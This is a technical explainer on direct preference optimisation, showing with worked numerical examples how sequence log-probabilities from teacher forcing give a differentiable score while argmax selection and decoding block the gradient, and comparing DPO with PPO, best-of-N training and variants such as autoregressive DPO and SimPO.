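# Differentiable candidate scores in direct preference optimisation, and why discrete selection blocks the gradient

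## Complete responses, candidate pools and gradients

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human preferences. Each training example consists of a prompt, a response that people preferred and a response that they rejected. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as an alternative to reinforcement learning. Roitman (2026) notes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that DPO removes the need for a separate reward model and a reinforcement-learning loop. DPO computes the model's probability for each response, compares it with the probability from a frozen earlier copy of the model, and adjusts the model so that the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

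People judge a language model on complete responses (is the answer right, is the reply helpful), but the model produces a response by picking one small unit of text after another, and no useful gradient passes through these discrete choices. DPO avoids this problem by computing the probability of a response that already exists, which involves no picking and gives an exact number that training can differentiate. Other scores need less computation and use only the model's output before it has written anything. *Inferring from Logits* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025) mentions DPO alongside these estimates because neither involves generating text, but DPO uses the exact probability instead of an estimate.

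### Tokens, logits and decoding

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. The set of possible tokens, the vocabulary, is fixed. GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 50,257 of them, and some current models have more than 200,000, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). Given a stretch of text, the model outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A logit can be positive or negative and of any size, and a higher one means a more likely next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

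p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

where z_v is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The results are all positive and add up to one. They also vary smoothly: a slight change in any logit slightly changes every probability.

Decoding is the process of producing text from these probabilities. The program picks one token, appends it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats until it picks a special end-of-sequence token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after adjusting them. For instance, a temperature setting rescales the logits before the softmax, and top-k filtering sets all but the k highest logits to minus infinity, which gives the other tokens zero probability. Greedy decoding is the case k = 1, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in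 language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out. Whichever rule the program follows, each step ends in a discrete selection, which adds one token to the text and discards the rest of the distribution.

### Gradients

The logits depend on the model's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training uses a loss, a single number that is lower when the output is better. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives, one per parameter. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on new data.

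Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the loss and working backwards through every operation that led to it, multiplying by the derivative of each operation in turn (the chain rule of calculus). Matrix multiplications, softmax and logarithms all have usable derivatives. If an operation has a derivative of zero, or none at all, the parameters that affect the loss only through that operation receive no signal from the loss.

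### The probability of a complete response

Call the prompt x and the response y, with tokens y_1, y_2 and so on up to y_T. The probability of the whole response is the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of its second token given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

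The sequence log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the preceding tokens. This factorisation is exact because it follows from the definition of conditional probability, so a model that outputs only next-token distributions still determines a probability for any complete text. The sum must include the end-of-sequence token for the text to count as complete.

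A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which is above zero, so each extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give the arithmetic for a text in which each token has probability 0.9, a very confident prediction. The whole text has a probability of about 0.5% at 50 tokens and about 0.0027% at 100. A low probability is therefore normal for any response of ordinary length, and is by itself a poor guide to the response's quality. Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities because the product would soon be too small to store accurately.

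To compute the sum for a given text, the program uses teacher forcing, which means it feeds the model the text itself and reads off the probability of each token without generating any text. In Roitman's account for DPO, the program joins prompt and response into one sequence and runs the model over it. At every position in the response, it applies the log-softmax to the logits and keeps the entry for the token that actually appears there. It then adds up these entries, leaving out the prompt and any padding. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the look-up with the words "the orange cat", each treated as one token. The program looks up the entry for "orange" in the logits after "the", and the entry for "cat" in the logits after "orange". The sum of the two corresponding log-probabilities is the score for "orange cat" as a continuation of "the".

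Scoring a complete response takes one pass through the model, whatever the response's length. The whole text is available from the start, so the model can make its predictions for every position in parallel, while a causal mask stops each prediction from using later tokens. Decoding has to go step by step, because the model's input at step five includes the token that the program picked at step four. With a single pass, backpropagation can also run through all the time steps at once, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) notes.

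The sequence log-probability is the logarithm of how often the model would produce exactly this text if sampled many times. Cooper and colleagues used this to measure how much of a book a model has memorised. For a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, one pass gave Llama 1 30B a 35.2% chance of completing the quotation word for word, so it should take fewer than three attempts on average. An earlier group had generated such passages token by token and summed the log-probabilities. Both groups checked that the computed probabilities agreed with the frequencies in real samples. This agreement holds for a given decoding rule. The 35.2% figure assumes top-k filtering with k = 40, whereas the sequence log-probability in DPO uses the full softmax.

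### An example with three candidates

A candidate is one complete response, and a candidate pool is the set of candidates that a program chooses from or computes a loss over. Suppose a prompt has three candidates, people prefer B, and the model gives the candidates' tokens the log-probabilities below. The numbers are invented. For simplicity, the end-of-sequence token has probability 1 after each candidate, so it adds nothing to the sum of log-probabilities.

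| Candidate | Token log-probabilities | Sum | Probability of the whole candidate | Share within the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0, −3.0 | −4.0 | 0.0183 | 0.574 |
| B (preferred) | −1.5, −2.0, −1.0 | −4.5 | 0.0111 | 0.348 |
| C | −2.0, −4.0 | −6.0 | 0.0025 | 0.078 |

The last column is a softmax over the three sums, which is equivalent to dividing each candidate's probability by the pool's total, 0.0319. The shares exclude the nearly 97% of the model's probability that lies on responses outside the pool. B's share could rise because B became more probable, or only because A became less probable.

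A has the higher sum of token log-probabilities, partly because it has two tokens and B has three. B has the higher average per token, at −1.5 against −2.0. A candidate score is any number that a model assigns to a complete candidate, so the sum and the average are both candidate scores. They rank the pool differently, and only the sum is the log-probability of the response.

Either score also has a gradient. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives the derivative of the sum with respect to the logits at each position, as a step in deriving the gradient of DPO. For the token in the response, the derivative is one minus that token's probability, and for every other token in the vocabulary it is the negative of that token's probability. B's second token has a log-probability of −2.0, or a probability of 0.135, so the derivative for its logit is 0.865. The third token has a probability of 0.368,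 so its derivative is 0.632. A gradient step that raises B's score therefore raises the logits of all three of its tokens, with the largest push on the least probable, and lowers the logits of the other tokens at the same positions.

### Training on tokens and training on outcomes

Language models mostly learn from a next-token loss. The training program takes a text from the data, computes the log-probability of each token given the true tokens before it, and minimises the negative of the sum or average. For a single response, the summed loss is the negative sequence log-probability, so training with B as the target text starts from a loss of 4.5. The loss contains no term for alternative responses such as A, and no information about whether B is a good answer or just the one in the data.

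An outcome-level objective is defined on the complete response or the final answer, and it can differ badly from a token-level loss. In *Soft Teacher Forcing*, Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) fine-tuned small models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, with a loss on every token of the solution. They then measured accuracy by decoding greedily and checking only whether the final answer matched exactly. An unusual phrase in the reasoning raises the loss but may not reduce accuracy, while one wrong digit at the end makes the answer wrong but contributes only a single term to the loss.

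Training and use also differ in the text the model conditions on. Under teacher forcing it sees only correct prefixes, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Scheduled sampling is meant to reduce this mismatch by randomly replacing some of the true tokens with the model's own during training. When Fahes and colleagues tried it on Gemma2-2B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 44.7% to 46.4%. On three other benchmarks the change was smaller than the spread between training runs. Changing the prefixes therefore helped a little at best, and the loss was still computed on individual tokens.

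In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete response, something outside the model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is usually a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to stand in for human raters, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes. DPO is also an outcome-level method, because its data record which of two complete responses is better. Its gradient comes from the same token log-probabilities as the next-token loss, summed over each response and then compared.

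### Where candidate pools come from

A multiple-choice question includes its candidate pool. In the five question sets that Ma and colleagues used, each question has three to five options. The options are short, averaging from 1.5 tokens in a test of common-sense knowledge to 6.7 in MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. All the options for a question fit into the prompt, and exactly one is correct.

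Ma and colleagues also had models do medical coding, a much larger case in which the models assigned ICD-10-CM diagnoses to hospital patients from a pool of 94,739 candidates averaging 9.65 tokens each. The pool is the same for every patient, several candidates may be correct at once, and the full list is too long to fit in any prompt. Teacher forcing would still give an exact score for each code, but the model would have to process about 914,000 candidate tokens per patient.

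Open-ended requests come with no list of candidate replies, so the program samples several from the model and passes them to a judge, either a person or a reward model. Roitman describes training runs that sample eight replies to each prompt. These replies can be hundreds of tokens long, and the pool changes as the model changes. A DPO training example is the smallest useful pool, consisting of two replies and a judgment of which is better.

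In each of these settings the candidates exist as text before anyone scores them, so teacher forcing applies to every one. The usual practice for a fixed pool, however, is to decode a free-form answer and then match it to a candidate. For the multiple-choice sets, Ma and colleagues took the first option letter or option wording that appeared in the decoded text. For the diagnoses, they took the code whose description was closest in meaning to the text, as measured by a separate language model. This gives a usable prediction that can be marked right or wrong. But if the match is A when people prefer B, the training program receives only a right-or-wrong result, which it cannot backpropagate through the discrete token choices to the parameters that produced the logits.

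## Why choosing one candidate blocks the gradient

In the three-candidate example, A has the highest sequence log-probability, so a program that returns the top candidate returns A, even though people prefer B. Training should raise B's score until B ranks first. Each score has a gradient, but selecting the top candidate blocks it.

### Argmax as a function of scores

Argmax returns the position of the largest number in a list. A one-hot vector can represent this position, with a 1 for the winner and 0s elsewhere. For A, B and C, with scores of −4.0, −4.5 and −6.0, the argmax is (1, 0, 0). Let the loss be 0 if the program returns B and 1 otherwise. The table shows what happens when B's score rises and the other two stay the same.

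| B's score | Change | Candidate returned | Loss | B's share within the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.5 | none | A | 1 | 0.348 |
| −4.4 | +0.1 | A | 1 | 0.371 |
| −4.0 | +0.5 | A or B (tie) | 1 or 0 | 0.468 |
| −3.9 | +0.6 | B | 0 | 0.493 |

The softmax share in the last column grows with every increase in B's score. The argmax stays at A until B's score reaches A's, then switches to B. The argmax is therefore piecewise constant, meaning that it has flat stretches separated by jumps. Its derivative is zero on the flat stretches and undefined at the jumps.

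*Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro et al., 2023) reduces the problem to a single binary choice. A variable z can be 0 or 1, and the program picks the value that makes z × s largest. It picks 1 when s is positive and 0 when s is negative, and either value will do when s = 0. When C is far behind, choosing between A and B is the same problem, with s equal to B's score minus A's. The derivative of z with respect to s is zero "almost everywhere", which means everywhere except at exact ties, and a value of s drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being a tie.

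By the chain rule, a parameter's effect on the loss is the product of its effect on the scores, the scores' effect on the argmax and the argmax's effect on the loss. The middle factor is zero, so the product is zero. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, call such derivatives well-defined but uninformative. Gradient descent therefore leaves every parameter unchanged, even though the loss here is at its worst value and not at the minimum that a zero gradient would normally suggest.

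The gradient is still blocked when there are more candidates to choose from. *Backpropagating through Structured Argmax using a SPIGOT* (2018) deals with a syntactic parser inside a neural network. The parser uses an argmax to pick one parse tree for a sentence, and the gradient of that argmax is also zero or undefined at every point.

Sampling has the same defect. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) describes the derivative of a sampled choice as undefined, since the same scores can lead to different picks. Fixing the random number in advance makes the choice an ordinary function of the scores, but that function is again piecewise constant. Suppose the program lays the three shares end to end from 0 to 1, so that A covers 0 to 0.574, B covers 0.574 to 0.922, and C covers the rest. A random number of 0.6 then selects B. If the scores change slightly,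 the boundaries move slightly, but 0.6 still falls within B's range and the program still selects B.

Ordinary classifiers also report the class with the highest score, yet gradient descent can train them. Niculae and colleagues explain that training seldom uses the loss that counts right and wrong answers. It uses a surrogate, commonly the negative log-probability of the correct class, which is computed directly from the scores without an argmax. The gradient disappears only when the discrete choice lies between the parameters and the loss.

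### Three cuts between the logits and the loss

An answer goes through several discrete steps before it is marked. Ma and colleagues formalise the procedure as full decoding, then a mapping from the decoded text to the pool of candidates, then an argmax over them. Backpropagation starts at the loss and reaches these steps in reverse order.

The gradient first reaches the step that chooses among candidates. The mapping gives each candidate a score, such as its similarity to the decoded text, and the argmax keeps only the position of the highest score. A small change in the scores usually leaves that position unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. If the training program replaced the argmax with a softmax over the scores, the gradient could continue.

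The gradient now reaches the mapping. A similarity measure usually turns both texts into vectors and compares them. This comparison is smooth, so the gradient can pass through it into the parameters of the model that produced the vectors. But that model receives the decoded text as a list of tokens, each an index into a table of vectors. As Blondel and Roulet point out, reading an item from a list is differentiable in the item's value but not in its position. The gradient could therefore train the similarity model, but it would not reach the language model that wrote the answer.

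Pattern matching has no smooth part. A rule that searches for the first option letter finds an A or a B, and there is no text halfway between the two. Niculae and colleagues give a similar example, in which a compiler cannot interpolate between two computer programs. A pattern-matching rule also tends to return a single candidate, which makes the mapping and the final pick the same step.

The model picks the answer's tokens before the mapping is applied. For a twenty-token answer, it makes twenty picks, each an argmax or a random draw over the vocabulary. The decoding steps are also connected through the model's internal vectors, which are continuous, so a gradient could travel between steps through them. But the mapping receives only the tokens, so every path from the loss back to the parameters crosses at least one token pick.

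Fixing one of these cuts therefore still leaves the language model without a gradient as long as another remains. The token picks also make the jumps in the loss hard to predict. A tiny change in the logits usually leaves all twenty tokens unchanged. But if it changes an early token, the model continues from a different prefix, so the rest of the answer may change and the loss can jump between 0 and 1.

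Teacher forcing also looks up entries by index, but the index comes from the given text and does not depend on the parameters. Training therefore needs only the derivative of the value at that index, which exists.

### Metrics, sparse rewards and slow decoding

Ma and colleagues list the interrupted gradient as one of three drawbacks of decoding, along with rewards that arrive once per outcome and the time decoding takes. Researchers often discuss outcome measures without a derivative alongside these drawbacks. These four problems can occur together, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

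A human verdict has no formula to differentiate, and a translation metric that counts matching word sequences changes in jumps. Replacing either with a smooth measure would still not restore the gradient. In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) use a reward model that is itself a language model with a numerical output. It turns each token into a vector, and they treat its output as a differentiable function of those vectors. They want to use the gradient of this function to steer a second model towards text with a higher reward. This works directly in diffusion models with continuous outputs, but with a language model the gradient stops at the sampled tokens, even though the reward model is smooth.

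Conversely, a measure without a derivative does not always block the gradient. DPO, for example, differentiates the two log-probabilities but not the human verdict.

A sparse reward arrives once per response, with no indication of which tokens earned it. This makes learning harder, because a response may contain one bad step among hundreds of good ones, but it does not make the gradient zero. The sequence log-probability is also a single number for the whole response, yet its gradient reaches every token. More frequent rewards would not restore the gradient, because even if a judge scored the text after every token, each score would still be a piecewise constant function of the logits that produced the argmax picks.

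Speed and differentiability are separate problems. Scoring the 94,739 diagnosis codes exactly is very slow but fully differentiable, whereas decoding a one-token answer is fast but has no gradient. The diffusion language models that Tejaswi and colleagues study are another example. They start from a fully masked text and fill in several positions at a time, without having to go from left to right, but filling each position still involves a discrete choice, which blocks the gradient.

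### The gradient of the chosen candidate's score

One way around the argmax is to let it choose A and then differentiate A's log-probability. This gives a well-defined, non-zero gradient because A is now treated as a fixed text, but it may not be the gradient of the original objective.

The argmax is the position of the winner, while the maximum is the winner's score, −4.0, which changes whenever A's score changes. If the pool has a single top candidate, the derivative of the maximum equals the derivative of that candidate's score, with the choice treated as a constant. Blondel and Roulet present several results of this kind, called envelope theorems. At a tie, the maximum has only one-sided derivatives. If A and B both scored −4.0, raising B's score would raise the maximum at a rate of 1, while lowering B's score would leave the maximum unchanged.

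A training step that increases this maximum makes the model more confident in A, the answer that people did not want. The shortcut is valid if the quantity being improved also decides the choice. Blondel and Roulet also treat the general case, in which one function decides the choice and another evaluates it, and the formula again includes the derivative of the argmax. Accuracy falls under the general case, because the model's scores decide the choice and human preference evaluates it. Similarly, when a variable affects both the condition of an if-else statement and the result of the branch that runs, the derivative includes only its effect through the branch.

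The program could also multiply the gradient of A's score by a reward, such as −1 for a wrong answer. This would push A's score down, which might help B, but the product is not the gradient of accuracy, which is zero under argmax. If the program instead draws the candidate at random from the model's own distribution, the product averaged over many draws equals the gradient of the expected reward. Score-function estimators are based on this result.

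Even when the maximum is the intended objective, its gradient reaches only the highest-scoring candidate. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) describes the consequences for systems that have to find a sound in a recording when the labels do not say where it occurs. The system scores many short stretches and uses the highest score for the whole recording. Early in training these scores are close to random, so the gradient may go to the wrong stretch, while all the others receive zero. This makes training unstable and sensitive to the starting parameters. A language model that scores a candidate pool poorly at the start would have the same problem.

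### Averages over random choices

A random draw from the pool is as discrete as an argmax, and each draw has a loss of exactly 0 or 1, but the average loss changes smoothly with the scores. If the program draws candidates according to their shares in the pool, it returns B 34.8% of the time, so the average loss is 0.652. Raising B's score by 0.1 lowers the average loss to 0.629.

The average loss is a sum over the candidates:

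average loss = Σ_i p_i L_i

where p_i is the probability of drawing candidate i and L_i is the loss if the program returns it. Each L_i is a constant. The parameters affect the average only through the probabilities, and these come from a softmax. In the example, the derivative with respect to B's score is −0.348 × 0.652, or −0.227, which matches the observed drop of about 0.023 for a rise of 0.1. No derivative of L_i appears anywhere, so the losses could come from a human judge.

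If the program picks by argmax, averaging over prompts does not make accuracy a smooth function of the parameters. Accuracy on 1,000 questions is the average of 1,000 step functions, so it can change only in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, and its derivative is zero between steps. The random draw gives a smooth average because the probability of each outcome varies with the parameters.

The exact derivative requires the loss of every possible outcome, including those the program did not draw. This is easy for three candidates, but *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* points out that the brute-force calculation takes a separate forward and backward pass for each option, which becomes intractable for all but small sets. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 different sequences of ten tokens, so training on free text has to estimate the gradient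 from a small number of samples.

### Choices made by a verifier

The examples above use the model's own scores to choose a candidate. The scores can also come from an outside verifier, as in best-of-N, where the model writes N responses and the program returns the highest-scoring one. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) names the non-differentiable argmax as the main difficulty in training a model for best-of-N.

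For a given set of responses, the verifier's scores do not depend on the model's parameters, so even a large change in the parameters would not change the choice. A model that chose by its own scores might switch from A to B. The derivative of the individual choice is useless in both cases. With a verifier, the parameters affect the outcome by changing which responses the model is likely to write, and this effect is smooth on average.

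Chow and colleagues give a closed form for the success rate of best-of-N when every response is either right or wrong and the verifier can tell which. If a single response to the prompt is wrong with probability p, best-of-N fails only when all N responses are wrong, so it succeeds with probability 1 − p^N. When p is 0.7 and N is 4, the success rate is 76.0%. If training lowers p to 0.69, the success rate rises to 77.3%.

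The verifier changes which gradient is correct. The derivative of 1 − p^N shows that a small gain in single-response accuracy improves best-of-N accuracy by N p^(N−1) times as much, or 1.37 times in this example. If the program instead weighted the gradient of the selected response's log-probability by a reward of 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, the average result would be 2.53 times the gradient of single-response accuracy, rather than the correct 1.37 times. That rule is correct for responses sampled directly from the model, but here the verifier's selection has already made right responses more likely. For rewards in general, Chow and colleagues derive a gradient with an additional term for competing responses that the verifier would have ranked above the selected one.

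## What direct preference optimisation requires of a score

DPO trains on pairs of responses that people compared before training began, whereas in best-of-N a verifier chooses among responses the model has just written. The DPO data already record which response in each pair is better, so the training program doesn't have to choose. It only needs a score for each response that lets the recorded choice change the model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived these scores from the objective already used in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

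### From a reward to a log-probability

The older method starts by fitting a reward model r(x, y) to the human comparisons. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two rewards into the probability of a preference:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and an advantage of 1 gives 0.73. The language model then trains to maximise

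average of r(x, y) − β KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

where the average runs over responses that the model p_θ samples, and p_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training. The KL divergence is the average, over the model's own responses, of log p_θ(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets the price of departing from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model could collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

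They also call this objective non-differentiable because language generation is discrete. This is slightly imprecise, because the average reward is smooth in the parameters, as is the average loss over random draws from the three-candidate pool. The difficulty is estimating the gradient of the average reward from samples, which is usually done with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

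DPO takes another route, which starts from the known solution of the objective. For any reward function, the best possible model is

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β KL(p_θ ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at p_θ = p*.

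Suppose that A, B and C are the only possible responses, and that the reference model gives them their shares within the pool, 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078. Let the reward be 0.1 for B and 0 for the others, with β = 0.1. The factor exp(r/β) is then 2.718 for B and 1 for the others. Z(x) is 1.598, and the optimal shares are 0.359 for A, 0.592 for B and 0.049 for C.

With real text, Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write, so no program can use the formula this way round. Solving it for the reward gives

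r(x, y) = β log [p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In the example, the first term is 0.053 for B and −0.047 for A. The second term, β log Z(x), is 0.047 for both because Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Adding the two terms gives rewards of 0.1 for B and 0 for A, which differ by the same 0.1 as the first terms alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so Z(x) cancels.

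What remains is to put the model being trained in the place of p* and make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ( β [log p_θ(B | x) − log p_ref(B | x)] − β [log p_θ(A | x) − log p_ref(A | x)] )

This is the loss for training a reward model, with β log [p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. The KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says the constraint is implicit in the reference model.

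Writing the reward this way does not restrict which preferences the method can represent. Adding a function of the prompt alone to a reward changes neither the preferences nor the optimal model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of rewards that differ only by such a function contains exactly one with the implicit form, provided the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. They assume the Bradley–Terry model of human judgment and unrestricted probability distributions.

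### The gradient and the worked example

The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

−β w [∇ log p_θ(B | x) − ∇ log p_θ(A | x)]

where w = σ(implicit reward of A − implicit reward of B). This weight is the probability that the current model implies for the wrong order, so it is large when the model has the pair the wrong way round. (The appendix of the paper prints this formula with the two responses swapped inside σ, which is a slip. The version in the main text is correct.)

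In this example, the preferred response B has a sequence log-probability of −4.5, and the rejected response A has one of −4.0. β is 0.1, and the reference model is a copy of the starting model. Both implicit rewards are therefore zero at the start, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693 and w is 0.5. Gradient descent moves against the gradient of the loss, so the update direction is 0.05 times the gradient of log p(B) minus 0.05 times the gradient of log p(A).

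A's higher starting score plays no part in this. The loss depends only on how far the two log-probabilities have moved apart since training began:

| Gain of log p(B) over log p(A) | Implied preference for B | Loss | Weight on each gradient (β w) | Probability of B divided by that of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.050 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.512 | 0.668 | 0.049 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.038 | 90 |
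| 22 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.010 | 2.2 billion |

B becomes as probable as A when the gain is 0.5, but the loss does not change in any special way at that point. A pair with a larger initial gap could reach a much lower loss while the rejected response is still more probable. The bottom row results from the small β. If people prefer B nine times out of ten, the optimal model multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by 9^(1/β), which is about 3.5 billion here. With β = 1, the factor would be 9.

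The update also has a simple form at the first token. A and B share the prompt, so the model computes a single set of logits for that position. If the two responses start with different tokens, the logit of B's first token gets a push of +0.05 and the logit of A's first token gets a push of −0.05. For every other token, the push from raising B and the push from lowering A cancel. From the second position onwards the prefixes differ, so the model computes separate logits for each response and the pushes no longer cancel.

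The weight w matters. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one without this weight. On summarisation prompts, the resulting model produced long runs of the word "when". A log-probability has no lower bound, so an unweighted objective keeps lowering it even when the response's probability is already negligible. In DPO, w shrinks as the preferred response's score rises further above the rejected one's, which weakens the update, although the preferred response can still lose probability during training.

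### Four premises

The case for building the loss out of log-probabilities has four premises:

- The label compares complete responses.
- Gradient descent needs a loss that is differentiable in the model's parameters.
- Text that the model decodes is not differentiable in the parameters.
- The log-probability of a given response is differentiable in the parameters.

If all four premises hold, a program can train on the label by backpropagation when the loss contains the log-probabilities of A and B, but not when it contains text that the model decodes during training. Each premise is roughly right but needs some qualification.

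### Labels for complete responses, scores for tokens

In the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used, each of about 170,000 conversations ends with two replies and a label showing which one a person preferred, but no labels for individual words. The implicit reward still splits into one term per token, because the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In a 2024 analysis, Rafailov and others interpret these terms as token-level values in the sense of reinforcement learning. The split holds for any label, so it is not evidence about which words people liked. The DPO gradient gives every token of B the same weight.

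Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, change the loss itself. They apply the Bradley–Terry model to prefixes, the partial responses up to each position, and multiply the resulting probabilities. Let d_i be the gain of B's i-th token over A's i-th token, measured against the reference model. The two losses for one pair are then

DPO: −log σ(β Σ_i d_i)

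Autoregressive DPO: −Σ_i log σ(β d_i)

At the start of training every d_i is zero, so the two gradients are identical, but they differ later. Suppose the gains at three positions are 10, −6 and 0, with β = 0.1. DPO adds the gains and gives every position the same weight, σ(−0.4), which is 0.40. Autoregressive DPO gives the positions weights of 0.27, 0.65 and 0.50, so the second position, where B has fallen behind, gets the largest weight.

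Oi and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than DPO on two mathematics benchmarks with all four models. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 68.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 87.0% to 88.1% for Qwen-3-8B. On AlpacaEval 2, a conversation test, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 40.3% to 45.8%. For the main mathematics results, they split each response into 256 pieces instead of single tokens. Of the nine ways of splitting they compared, this was the best or joint best for Llama and Gemma on both benchmarks, so those two models' margins over DPO may be slightly overstated. Most of the other fine-grained settings still beat DPO.

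None of this required finer labels. Oi and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask people to rate single tokens after an unfinished response, and for the conversation data, a ranking model compared complete replies. The prefix-wise model is thus an assumption about how a preference between whole responses relates to their parts, and it is strange if taken literally. With equal rewards and three positions, it gives A and B each a probability of 0.125 of beating the other. The remaining 0.75 covers outcomes in which each response wins at some positions, which the data never record. The loss may still be a useful way to spread the gradient over the tokens. The premise about labels holds, but it does not determine how the loss should combine the token scores.

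### Gradients without a differentiable choice

The premise about gradient descent holds for backpropagation from the loss to the parameters, but not for all learning from preferences. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same comparisons less directly, through the reward model. This approach usually uses policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which need no derivative through the sampled tokens.

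Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on summarising Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, while PPO's beat them 57% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of direct comparisons. Training on human preferences with PPO also improved the summaries, since those from the model before preference training won only 43% of the time against PPO's. In dialogue, however, a publicly available PPO model did no better than its base model under any prompt or temperature they tried.

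DPO's inventors ran these experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, describe DPO as generally considered less robust than the older method and more prone to overfitting. Both methods can learn from comparisons, so the need for a loss with an ordinary derivative comes from how DPO is constructed, not from preference learning in general.

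Policy-gradient methods and DPO both need a differentiable log-probability for a fixed response, but neither needs the choice of that response to be differentiable. Policy-gradient methods multiply the gradient of a sampled response's log-probability by a number that depends on the response's reward. DPO multiplies the same kind of gradient by +β w or −β w.

### Decoded text and missing labels

Even if decoding were differentiable, putting decoded text in the loss would require a way to score it. Suppose the model wrote a fourth response, D, halfway through training. The data record which of A and B was preferred but contain no judgement of D, so there would be no score for D to differentiate. The older method gets this score from its reward model, which can score any text.

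DPO avoids both obstacles by using only the two responses that people compared, so its loss contains no information about any other response. Many models therefore minimise the loss equally well, and the optimal model p* is only one of them. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a minimiser of the DPO loss can distribute probability in any way over the responses that never appear in the data. In the example, the loss would not change if A and B each lost the same fraction of their probability to C, because the ratio of A to B would stay the same.

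Because the model's parameters are shared across responses, training on a labelled pair can also change the probabilities of unlabelled responses, for better or worse. Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair. The step raised the probability of the preferred response, lowered that of the rejected one, and hardly changed those of unrelated responses. It also noticeably raised the probability of an unlabelled response similar in meaning to the preferred one.

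### Which differentiable scores qualify

For a model that generates one token at a time, the log-probability of a given response is exact and differentiable. Many other scores are also differentiable, such as the average log-probability per token or an estimate from the logits of the first output step. But the derivation also requires the score in the implicit reward to be the log-probability of the complete response under the distribution from which the model generates. Otherwise, minimising the loss no longer leads to p*, the solution of the original objective.

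If the example used the average instead of the sum, the loss would still start at 0.693 with the same weight of 0.05, but the program would divide B's gradient by three and A's by two. Each of B's tokens would then get a weight of 0.017, and each of A's a weight of −0.025. Training would still run, but it would no longer solve the penalised reward problem.

A score other than the exact log-probability can still work well. SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, uses a length-normalised score and no reference model. In the AlpacaEval 2 comparison by Oi and colleagues, it scored 44.7%, compared with 40.3% for DPO. The derivation explains why the exact log-probability is the right score for one particular objective. Only experiments can show whether that objective gives the best model, and in this comparison it did not.

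### What the loss leaves out

The published code for the DPO loss is a short function that takes β, the log-probabilities from the model being trained and from the reference model, and the indices that mark which response in each pair is preferred. It receives no tokens and calls no decoding routine, because teacher forcing has already produced the log-probabilities.

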